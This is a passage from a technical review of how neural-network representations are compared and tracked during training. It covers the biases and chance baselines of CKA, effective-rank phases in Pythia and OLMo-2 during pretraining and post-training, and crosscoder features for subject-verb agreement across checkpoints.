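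The opposite error occurs when the same input lies far out in both snapshots, because it then dominates both similarity tables and CKA approaches 1 regardless of the other inputs. Language models are prone to this. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds abnormally large activations in a few fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token (a word or piece of a word) of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Cosine similarity has the same problem. When *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged activations over all tokens, even random pairs of words had a similarity of about 1.000 because of one early token. Leaving out the first position fixed this. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) instead removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA. Since the network may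 use those dimensions, it is safer to report the score with and without them.

Researchers can also change CKA on purpose with little change in a network's behaviour. Davari and colleagues trained a classifier to keep its outputs while the grid of CKA scores between its layers took on a chosen pattern, in one case a Christmas tree. Accuracy fell from 85.9 percent to between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), language models were successfully trained to have low CKA with one another, and their output behaviour remained very similar. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA between two networks that compute the same function can be arbitrarily close to 0.

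Ordinary training does not optimise CKA, and Davari and colleagues accept that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. Their results show that CKA and a network's behaviour can disagree, but not how often they do in practice.

### How much similarity chance produces

Two unrelated representations often have a CKA well above 0. CKA compares two tables, each holding the similarities between inputs in one representation. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors lie almost at right angles to each other, so each input resembles only itself. Both tables then have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and the matching diagonals raise the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate score for two random matrices of 0.5 when they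 have as many neurons as inputs, and 0.91 when they have ten times as many neurons as inputs. The paper also compares image networks with brain recordings. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the right images hardly lowered ordinary CKA.

Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and corrects the remaining entries, and it scored the shuffled recordings at zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, add a correction for recording only some of the neurons. Brain researchers need this correction more than researchers who study artificial networks, because the latter can record every neuron.

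Shuffling also gives a chance level for ordinary CKA. According to *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), the expected score after randomly reordering the rows of $Y$ is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{PR_X\,PR_Y}}{n-1}.$$

In that work, which studies game-playing agents, one image encoder's raw score was 3.44 times another's. Dividing each score by its encoder's chance level reduced the ratio to 1.14.

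Suppose a layer's participation ratio grows from 20 early in training to 200 at the end, and the researcher uses 1,000 inputs. By the formula, the chance level of the layer's similarity to the last checkpoint rises from 0.06 to 0.20. Part of an upward similarity curve across checkpoints could therefore come from the layer using more dimensions.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn shuffling into a correction for any measure. They shuffle the rows many times (200 in their tests), take a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the observed score:

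$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2 after rescaling. If the researcher searches many pairs of layers and reports the best match, they must run the same search on the shuffled data, because the highest chance score rises with the number of pairs compared.

The shuffle assumes that the rows are interchangeable, and often they aren't. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* compares scenes from training levels with different scenes from new levels, so the rows did not correspond. CKA was still 13 to 86 standard deviations above the shuffled scores, because paired rows came from the same moment in their episodes. Two sets of hidden states from a recurrent network could also match simply because both encode position in the sequence. Shuffling only among rows from the same position would remove that effect.

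### Controls for a stability test

A claim that a network's geometry is stable needs five controls: held-out inputs, a chance baseline, an untrained network, a second measure and a check on behaviour.

The inputs should be new to the network, since a pattern in the training data may not hold on other data. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) added a training objective that rewarded high CKA between the representations of different subjects. CKA rose on the training batches, but agreement on held-out data fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the objective's weight increased from 0 to 30. The comparison should also use enough inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

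The chance baseline should be computed separately for every checkpoint and layer because effective rank varies between them. A comparison with an untrained network is still needed, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even with random weights, and shuffling destroys this resemblance along with any that was learned. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) adopts a remedy from Cui and colleagues, who found spuriously high CKA between random networks and used regression to remove the inputs' own similarity from both tables. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), untrained networks also shared dimensions with one another far above chance.

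Davari and colleagues give a case where this control changes the conclusion. They compared a trained image classifier with an untrained one and with one that had memorised random labels. CKA between the early layers was high in both comparisons, although the filters looked entirely different and were not equally useful when tested with probes. The untrained network in a checkpoint study is the checkpoint at step 0, while the control in a study of layers or time steps is the same comparison run before training.

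The second similarity measure should be insensitive to different changes from the first. If CKA stays high but Procrustes distance rises after both point clouds are scaled to the same size, the change is probably in the directions with less variance. If CKA is low, the cause may be noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong irrelevant noise can push CKA between otherwise identical representations down to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of meaningful dimensions and $P$ the number of inputs, so ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs give 0.1. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), an example of current practice, reports CKA with confidence intervals and permutation tests, along with nearest-neighbour overlap and SVCCA.

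A CKA of 0.9 between two checkpoints does not establish that the later network can use the earlier one's activations, either directly or after a rotation. To test this, a researcher can feed the earlier checkpoint's activations into the later one's upper layers and measure the loss. If the loss barely rises, the later network can use the old representation directly. If the loss rises sharply but recovers after a rotation fitted on separate inputs, the information is still there in different coordinates.

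### Which comparisons survive

Researchers who still use similarity scores can point out that many of their conclusions depend on which of several scores is highest, not on the absolute value. In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, for example, the correct layer had the highest linear CKA score in 99.3 percent of cases. Chance similarity cannot explain this result, because it would always favour the layer with the highest effective rank. Kornblith and colleagues also found much less similarity between trained and untrained networks than between networks trained on different image datasets.

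The order in which layers settle is fairly reliable for the LSTMs, because cosine distance agreed with CCA. Comparisons between models of different sizes are more doubtful. The larger Pythia models had higher CKA with their last checkpoint, but they are also wider, which raises the CKA expected by chance unless there are enough inputs to make it negligible.

Gröger and colleagues found that such a correction can change results substantially. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models to test the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that more capable models converge on the same representation. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models stayed at about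 0.85. By chance, two models would share on average only $k/(n-1)$ of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours among $n$ inputs, or about 1 percent with the 1,024 inputs used here, regardless of the models' width.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only in local neighbourhoods. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It links all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links that two models share. Agreement on these links also survived calibration and generally grew with capability. When they required the distances to match as well, agreement weakened at both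 the local and global scales.

The evidence that separately trained models share relations between inputs is stronger than the evidence that they share distances. A single network may also preserve distances across checkpoints, since each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one, but researchers would have to measure distances directly to show this.

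## Language models in pretraining and post-training: how many dimensions they use

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of activation vectors is spread across. Unlike a similarity score, which compares two snapshots of a network, it can be computed from a single snapshot, so a researcher can plot its value at every checkpoint during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this for two families of open language models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. The loss fell almost steadily, while effective rank fell, rose and then fell again. Li and colleagues link these phases to the abilities the models were gaining at the time.

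In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models with different settings. They found that effective rank mostly reflected those settings and was a poor guide to performance.

### The covariance spectrum

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through every checkpoint. From each passage they kept one vector, the last layer's activations at the last token, which determines the model's prediction of the next token. These vectors are the $M$ rows of an activation matrix $F$. Once the columns are centred, the covariance matrix is $\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{M}F^{\top}F$. Its eigenvalues $\sigma_1\geq\sigma_2\geq\dots$ are the variances of the vectors along their principal directions, and together they form the *covariance spectrum*.

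Dividing each variance by the total gives a share $p_i$. The version of effective rank called RankMe is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

If the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions, RankMe is exactly $k$. The square of four points used earlier has equal variance along both axes, so its effective rank is 2. Stretching the first axis by 3 multiplies its variance by 9. The two axes then have 0.9 and 0.1 of the total variance, and the effective rank drops to about 1.38.

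Papers differ in how they compute the shares. Billa uses singular values, as do Kulkarni and colleagues. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so the stretched square has shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.75. Its participation ratio is 1.22. Effective ranks from different papers can be compared only if the papers define effective rank the same way.

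Li and colleagues also measured how quickly the variances shrink from one direction to the next. In language models, the variances roughly follow a power law, $\sigma_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, with *decay exponent* $\alpha$. With an exponent of 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance, and the effective rank in a space of 1,000 dimensions is about 180. With an exponent of 2, the tenth direction has a hundredth of the first one's variance, and the effective rank in the same space is about 5.

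Neither number depends on which input is at which position. When the second and third inputs of the square swap positions, all four similarity measures change, but the effective rank stays at 2. A constant effective rank therefore does not prove that the geometry is stable. A change in effective rank is more informative, because neither rotation nor uniform enlargement can cause it.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

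The models came from Pythia and OLMo-2, a family that the research institute AI2 trained on about 4 trillion tokens and released with intermediate checkpoints. In the first phase, while the learning rate was ramping up, variance quickly concentrated in a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text. In continuations printed by Li and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 at step 1,000 described the sky as "dark, dark, dark" until the sample ended. By step 920,000, the same model wrote mostly coherent prose.

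In the second phase, which Li and colleagues call entropy-seeking, effective rank grew two- to threefold. In the third, the compression-seeking phase, the leading directions gained variance relative to the rest and effective rank fell again. The sequence appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in both OLMo-2 models, on several text datasets, and in both intermediate and final layers. A long run may have more than three phases, since the larger OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

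Billa reproduced the early part of the pattern in three Pythia models. On seven sets of test prompts, RankMe fell 50 to 90 percent from step 0 to a low between steps 32 and 256, then partly recovered. Billa also asked whether the geometry changes before a new ability emerges. On a hard logical-deduction task, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's effective rank was lowest at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, roughly 49,000 steps before the ability emerged. Accuracy was still 0 percent at step 10,000, then reached 24 percent at step 50,000 and 50 percent at the end of training.

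The collapse and recovery seem to happen whether or not a model goes on to learn the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, effective rank on the same prompts fell to a similar low, 6.8 against 7.8, but accuracy peaked at 28 percent and then dropped to 4 percent. This casts doubt on Billa's view that the collapse and recovery are a precursor of the ability.

The size of the first drop also depends on the network's initial weights. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, replaced the weights inside the layers of trained models with random numbers in 156 test runs. Activations in the deep layers mostly drifted towards a few dimensions when the random weights were small, and mostly spread over many when they were large. Eight trained models from five families all settled in the same region, although their widths ranged from 1,536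 to 5,120. Within a single document, their token vectors typically varied along about 117 directions, as measured by the participation ratio. A large early fall in effective rank may therefore reflect the scale of the initial weights as much as what the network has learned.

In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped the vectors in the second-to-last layer by the token that came next in the text, and sorted those tokens into ten broad categories. The total variance splits exactly into variance between categories, between tokens within a category, and between contexts that lead to the same token. In Pythia, variance between categories made up about 3 percent of the total until step 16. This share jumped between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first 512 steps, and fell to about 6 percent between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of six model sizes, it then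 rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

This suggests that in the first two phases the model first separates broad kinds of next token, which takes few dimensions, and then uses more dimensions to distinguish contexts. Abrahao has not yet matched his phases to those of Li and colleagues on the same checkpoints, so the correspondence is only approximate. The pattern also appears outside Pythia. In the smaller OLMo-2 model, the category share rose from 0.2 percent at the start to 20 percent after a billion tokens, fell to 8 percent after 21 billion and rose again to 12 percent after 1.3 trillion.

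Abrahao also describes an error that is relevant to any study of checkpoints. His software loaded the final Pythia-2.8B model eight times instead of eight different checkpoints. The resulting curve was perfectly flat, as it would be if the geometry were stable. For OLMo-2, he computed a fingerprint of the weights at each checkpoint to make sure the weights differed.

### What the models learn in each phase

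Language models seem to learn which words are common before they learn much about context. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used regressions to predict the probabilities models assign to words. The influence of a word's frequency rose sharply from near zero early in training, then fell. When that influence peaked, the regressions explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in the models' probabilities.

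Li and colleagues studied the next step, the learning of short phrases, by comparing Pythia models with an *∞-gram model*, a lookup procedure with no neural network. It takes the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the training corpus and predicts the next token from what followed that run there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the matching run was at most five tokens long in 89 percent of cases. Li and colleagues define *distributional memorisation* as the rank correlation between the language model's probabilities and the ∞-gram model's. A high score means that the language model follows the statistics of short phrases, not that it recites whole passages.

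In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, this score rose during the expansion phase, peaked towards the end of it, and then levelled off or fell slightly. So memorisation increased while effective rank was increasing, but Kulkarni and colleagues associate memorisation with low effective rank in their summary of the result.

The models' accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy rose suddenly at about the time memorisation stopped growing, so most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues conclude that expansion helps the models learn short-phrase statistics, while compression helps them use longer context.

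The timing supports the first half of this better than the second. Trivia questions are usually short, and answering one without a reference text requires having stored the fact, so the jump could reflect knowledge of more facts. It could also come from the scoring, because an answer of several tokens counts only if every token is right, which can make gradual improvement look sudden.

Li and colleagues also correlated SciQ accuracy with effective rank across the checkpoints of each model. The correlations were between −0.64 and −0.89 in Pythia and −0.62 in the smaller OLMo-2 model, so accuracy tended to be higher when effective rank was lower. But accuracy also rose during expansion, when effective rank was growing. The negative sign therefore probably reflects how many checkpoints came from the compression phase. Any quantity that drifts in one direction for most of a run will correlate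 with accuracy, and neighbouring checkpoints are too similar to count as independent observations. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

### Keeping and removing the leading directions

In one experiment, Li and colleagues went beyond correlation by removing the directions with the most variance from trained models' activations and measuring SciQ accuracy. They then did the reverse, keeping only those directions.

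| Model | All directions | Only top 10 | Only top 50 | Without top 10 | Without top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.199 | 0.326 | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

SciQ questions have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. Pythia-1B did no better than guessing when it kept only its ten leading directions, but did as well as the full model when only those ten were removed. The information needed for SciQ must therefore lie largely in the many low-variance directions, which barely affect linear CKA.

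Li and colleagues argue that this justifies measures that use the whole spectrum, such as RankMe. It also makes RankMe harder to interpret. In the compression phase, effective rank falls because the leading directions take a larger share of the variance, yet removing those directions has almost no effect on SciQ accuracy. Removing them should also raise effective rank considerably. In the 1,000-dimensional example with a decay exponent of 1, removing the ten leading directions raises it from about 180 to about 470. Effective rank can therefore change greatly while accuracy stays almost unchanged, at least on this one multiple-choice test.

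### A toy model of the three phases

Li and colleagues investigated why effective rank rises and falls by studying a model simple enough to analyse. A matrix $\theta$ turns each input $x$ into a feature vector $f=\theta x$, and a second matrix $W$ turns the features into one score per class, where each class stands for a token in a vocabulary. Training uses gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which penalises low probability on the correct class.

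Let $f$ now denote the matrix of feature vectors for all the inputs, and let $A$ hold the errors, meaning each predicted probability minus its target of 1 or 0. With learning rate $\eta$, the features and the classifier change as

$$\dot f=-\eta A W^{\top},\qquad \dot W=-\eta f^{\top}A.$$

It follows that $f^{\top}f-WW^{\top}$ never changes. If this difference is zero at the start, the features and the classifier share the same principal directions and the same singular values $s_i$ throughout training. Each singular value then changes at the rate

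$$|\dot s_i|=\eta\,|g_i|\,s_i,\qquad g_i=u_i^{\top}A v_i,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the corresponding singular vectors of $f$ and $W$. The factor $g_i$ measures how much of the current error lies along direction $i$. Li and colleagues draw two lessons from the analysis. The model learns frequent classes first, because they dominate the error at the start, and it tends to put new information into directions that are already strong.

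In simulations, the frequent classes separated first. The cloud of representations then expanded and its effective rank rose as predictions for these classes became more confident. Finally, the rare classes began to separate. The model had too few dimensions to give each class its own direction, so it reused existing directions. The leading singular value grew faster than the second, and effective rank fell.

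The control experiments changed one condition at a time. When all classes were equally common, or when there were nearly as many dimensions as classes (three for four classes), effective rank kept growing and the compression phase disappeared. The compression phase also disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error. With squared error and unequal frequencies, the model learned only the most frequent classes. Real language models resemble the setup that produced compression in that some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

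The proof does not fully explain the compression seen in the simulations, because compression requires $g_i$ to be larger along the leading direction, and the theorem does not establish that. If every singular value grew at the same relative rate, the variance shares and effective rank would stay constant. The toy model also leaves out attention, depth and any interaction between inputs. It shows that skewed frequencies and a bottleneck can produce the pattern, but not that they cause it in Pythia.

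Billa's small transformers had between 128 and 1,024 dimensions and a vocabulary of only 41 characters. With more dimensions than characters, they had no bottleneck, but their effective rank still collapsed early and then recovered. This fits one part of the account, since in the toy model only the final compression depends on the bottleneck.

### Post-training

After pretraining, developers train a language model further to make it useful, which is called post-training. Li and colleagues followed post-training in Tülu 3.1, which AI2 built from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in three stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce good responses to instructions. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* has the model attempt problems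 and rewards answers that a program confirms are correct.

Effective rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO and fell throughout reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that it rose during DPO because the DPO loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used in image models. Those losses train a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones, and they are known to raise effective rank.

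They then tested the model on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition and measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than its predecessor at pass@16 but lower at pass@256.

Reinforcement learning of this kind makes some answers reliable and eliminates others, so the earlier model can overtake the later one when both get more attempts. Suppose the earlier model has a 2 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the later one has a 50 percent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. With 16 attempts per problem, the earlier model solves about 28 percent of the problems and the later one 50 percent. With 256 attempts, the earlier model solves 99 percent and the later one still solves 50 percent.

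Li and colleagues think the lower effective rank may explain the narrower range of solutions. The two changed together, but the experiment followed one model through three stages in a fixed order, each with its own data, so it cannot separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data or the order. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the same set of objectives in different orders, because collapse may depend on the whole sequence of stages. It also reports that collapse grows with the number of tokens in a stage. It is therefore risky to treat a rise or fall in rank as a fixed property of supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

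The evidence that a high effective rank makes a model fragile is weaker. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints reached a lower loss on held-out conversations from that set, but their loss on a different set stopped improving or got slightly worse. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on the second set and had another language model judge the two versions against each other. The version trained on the first set won 14 percent of comparisons for early checkpoints and 9 percent for late ones.

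Li and colleagues link this growing sensitivity to the higher effective rank of the later checkpoints. But SciQ accuracy in the same model correlates at −0.62 with effective rank over pretraining. This suggests that rank fell for much of the run, so the link may depend on which checkpoints one compares. The judge's test questions also resembled the second set, so the other version may simply have improved more.

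### The 108 models

Kulkarni and colleagues asked whether effective rank distinguishes good models from bad ones. They trained OLMo-style models of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. For each size, they trained 18 versions that differed in batch size (the number of training sequences used for each weight update), weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), learning rate, learning-rate schedule or amount of data.

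Their main measure was the effective rank, as a fraction of its maximum, of the *unembedding matrix*, the table of weights that turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Larger batches raised effective rank at every model size, though less in the larger models, while the loss improved up to a certain batch size and then got worse. Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, but models of the two smallest sizes performed best with weak decay, where effective rank was low.

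Models with similar loss could have very different geometries. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank varied from 40 to 80 percent of its maximum. Among the smallest models with a loss around 6.5, it varied from 10 to 80 percent.

Across all 108 models, a higher effective rank went with a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The correlation shrank to −0.13 after Kulkarni and colleagues accounted for model size and all the training settings. This second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because models of the same size differed only in their training settings, and removing the effect of those settings leaves little variation for any measure to explain. The correction would also hide any improvement that larger batches produced by raising effective rank. The pairs of models with equal loss and unequal rank are better evidence.

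The correlation may also be stronger in larger models. After the same correction, it was close to zero for models with 4 and 8 million parameters but −0.48 for those with 75 million, the only size at which it was statistically significant. Kulkarni and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from 18 models per size.

Kulkarni and colleagues also examined *saturation*, the tendency of small Pythia models to get worse near the end of training, which earlier researchers had attributed to low effective rank. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose late in training just as the effective rank of the unembedding matrix dropped sharply. They trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that each layer applied attention and the feed-forward network sequentially instead of in parallel. This model showed neither the drop in rank nor the rise in loss. Another version, trained with a smaller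 batch and less data, had a much lower effective rank but still did not get worse.

Low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues say it is not necessary either, but they show no model that got worse while its effective rank stayed high. The drop in Pythia-14M may still be a warning sign because it was sudden rather than gradual.

Effective rank was more useful for predicting the effect of rounding a model's weights to save memory. The smallest models trained with weak weight decay had performed well despite very low effective rank, but lost much of that performance after rounding.

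### Where the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. Li and colleagues follow activations through a single training run with fixed architecture, data and batch size. Kulkarni and colleagues mainly compare weights at the end of many runs that differ in these settings. Batch size can explain why one finished model has a higher effective rank than another, but not why rank rises and falls within a run with a fixed batch size. Across the 108 models, the effective rank of the activations also showed little relation to that of the unembedding matrix, and Kulkarni and colleagues advise against treating the two as interchangeable.

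The 108 models provide some evidence that the decline in learning rate during a run doesn't cause the late compression. Models whose learning rate fell to zero had a higher effective rank in the last layer than those that kept 10 percent of it, whereas compression would lower the effective rank.

Studies conflict on whether effective rank indicates ability. Kulkarni and colleagues measured last-token activations in the last layer, as Li and colleagues did. Across all 108 models, higher effective rank in that layer correlated with higher loss, with a coefficient of 0.77. This is the same direction as the SciQ result within runs, but the correlation comes from differences in model size and amount of data, and it was −0.01 after a linear correction for both. The last layer's effective rank also showed no consistent trend with the number of training tokens.

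This weakens the case for using effective rank to choose between models, but it does not refute the three phases. All 108 models are smaller than the smallest Li and colleagues studied. Kulkarni and colleagues also increased the batch size as well as the number of tokens, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of longer training. A better test would measure the last layer's effective rank at every checkpoint in several runs with different batch sizes. If the phases shifted with batch size but the gains on TriviaQA did not, the link between compression and factual recall would be a coincidence of timing.

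## Individual features across checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

Effective rank and the similarity scores each reduce a layer to one number. If CKA between two checkpoints is 0.9, one concept may have changed completely while the others stayed in place, or every concept may have moved a little. Researchers who already know which concept matters, such as harmfulness, can follow a single direction for it. To find concepts they did not choose in advance, researchers split the activations into many *features*, each a direction that is active on certain inputs, and follow each feature through training.

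In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked features involved in grammatical agreement across training checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Some features kept their influence on the models' answers throughout training, while others gained or lost it. Part of this change is probably real, but the method can also make a lasting concept look temporary.

### Why separately trained dictionaries do not match

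Researchers usually use a *sparse autoencoder* to find features in one model. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features. Because only a few features are active at once, many features respond to a recognisable pattern, such as plural nouns.

Comparing features across checkpoints is difficult if each checkpoint has its own autoencoder, because the features have no common numbering and matching them by similarity is unreliable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 features for one module of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were common to different seeds. So if 70 percent of features failed to match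 between two checkpoints, the mismatch could come from the autoencoders alone.

The mismatch is less serious than it looks from the percentage. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Each of the other features has little effect on its own, and these features seem to come from small groups of dimensions that each autoencoder divides up differently.

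Applying one checkpoint's autoencoder to all the others doesn't work either. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried this on the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M. An autoencoder trained on the final matrix failed on those from early checkpoints, and autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint needed far more active features. Only a dictionary trained on all the checkpoints together stayed sparse and gave each feature the same index throughout.

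### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note, introduced such a joint dictionary, the *crosscoder*. Let $x_c$ be the activation vector that checkpoint $c$ produces for a token. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature activations $f$ from all the checkpoints, then rebuilds each checkpoint's vector from that list:

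$$f=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f+b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column $i$ of the decoder $W^c_{\text{dec}}$ is feature $i$'s vector at checkpoint $c$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\sum_c\lVert x_c-\hat x_c\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W^c_{\text{dec},i}\rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which for each active feature is proportional to the feature's activation and the length of its vector.

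Since all checkpoints share the list $f$, a feature is active on the same tokens at every checkpoint, and only its direction and length can differ. A concept that broadens during training, say from the word "woman" to all nouns for people, must therefore appear as one feature that gets shorter and another that gets longer.

### Two measures of where a feature belongs

The *relative decoder norm* compares the lengths of a feature's vectors at two checkpoints:

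$$\text{RelDec}_i=\frac{\lVert W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert}{\lVert W^{c_1}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert+\lVert W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the feature is much stronger at the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it is much stronger at the second, and 0.5 means it is equally strong at both. This measure can be computed without a task, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

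Bayazit and colleagues wanted to know which features mattered for subject-verb agreement, so they measured *indirect effects*. After "The granddaughters of every customer", a model should prefer "don't" to "doesn't". Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong continuation minus that of the right one. A feature's indirect effect is the increase in $m$ when the researcher sets the feature to zero. The *relative indirect effect* is the second checkpoint's share of the total:

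$$\text{RelIE}_i=\frac{|\text{IE}^{c_2}_i|}{|\text{IE}^{c_1}_i|+|\text{IE}^{c_2}_i|}$$

If removing a feature raises $m$ by 0.2 at the first checkpoint and by 0.6 at the second, its relative indirect effect is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. With three checkpoints, each feature gets three shares that add to 1. Testing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between each feature's actual activation and zero.

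The shares don't show the size or sign of a feature's effect. A feature that harms agreement at one checkpoint and helps it by the same amount at the next scores 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both.

Components' effects on predictions are worth measuring as well as their activity. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) decomposed the activations of seven models at eight checkpoints each and looked for small sets of components that preserved the models' predictions. The typical set used 6.6 percent of the available capacity and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, but it reconstructed the activations barely better than replacing every vector with the average one. A model's predictions can thus depend on a small part of a layer's geometry, at least for one predicted token per text. Bernas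 and colleagues did not follow individual components from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### Choosing the checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about a billion parameters each. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer's output, using 400 million tokens from each model's training data or, for BLOOM, from a similar collection.

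They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in agreement accuracy and in the average cosine similarity between activations. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance (50 percent) to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. A smaller change at 1 billion tokens suggested that Pythia learned some kinds of agreement, such as agreement with irregular plurals, before harder ones. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off near 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until 3 trillion. Cosine similarity alone cannot rule out that this later change was only a rotation. The crosscoders provide some evidence about which features were involved.

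### Features that persist, appear and vanish

For each checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the largest indirect effects and described them from the text that activated them most. The annotators did not see the relative indirect effects while doing this. These are some of the features from the crosscoder trained on three Pythia checkpoints:

| Feature | Responds to | Share at 1B tokens | Share at 4B | Share at 286B |
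|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4897 | Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 3852 | "man", usually as a noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 11274 | Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10523 | Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 6746 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

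The feature for "-ists" matters at the first two checkpoints and then fades. The feature for plural nouns that refer to people has almost no effect at 1 billion tokens but matters at both later checkpoints. The features for verb-derived nouns and prepositions have most of their influence after accuracy has levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from specific words and word endings to more abstract grammatical categories.

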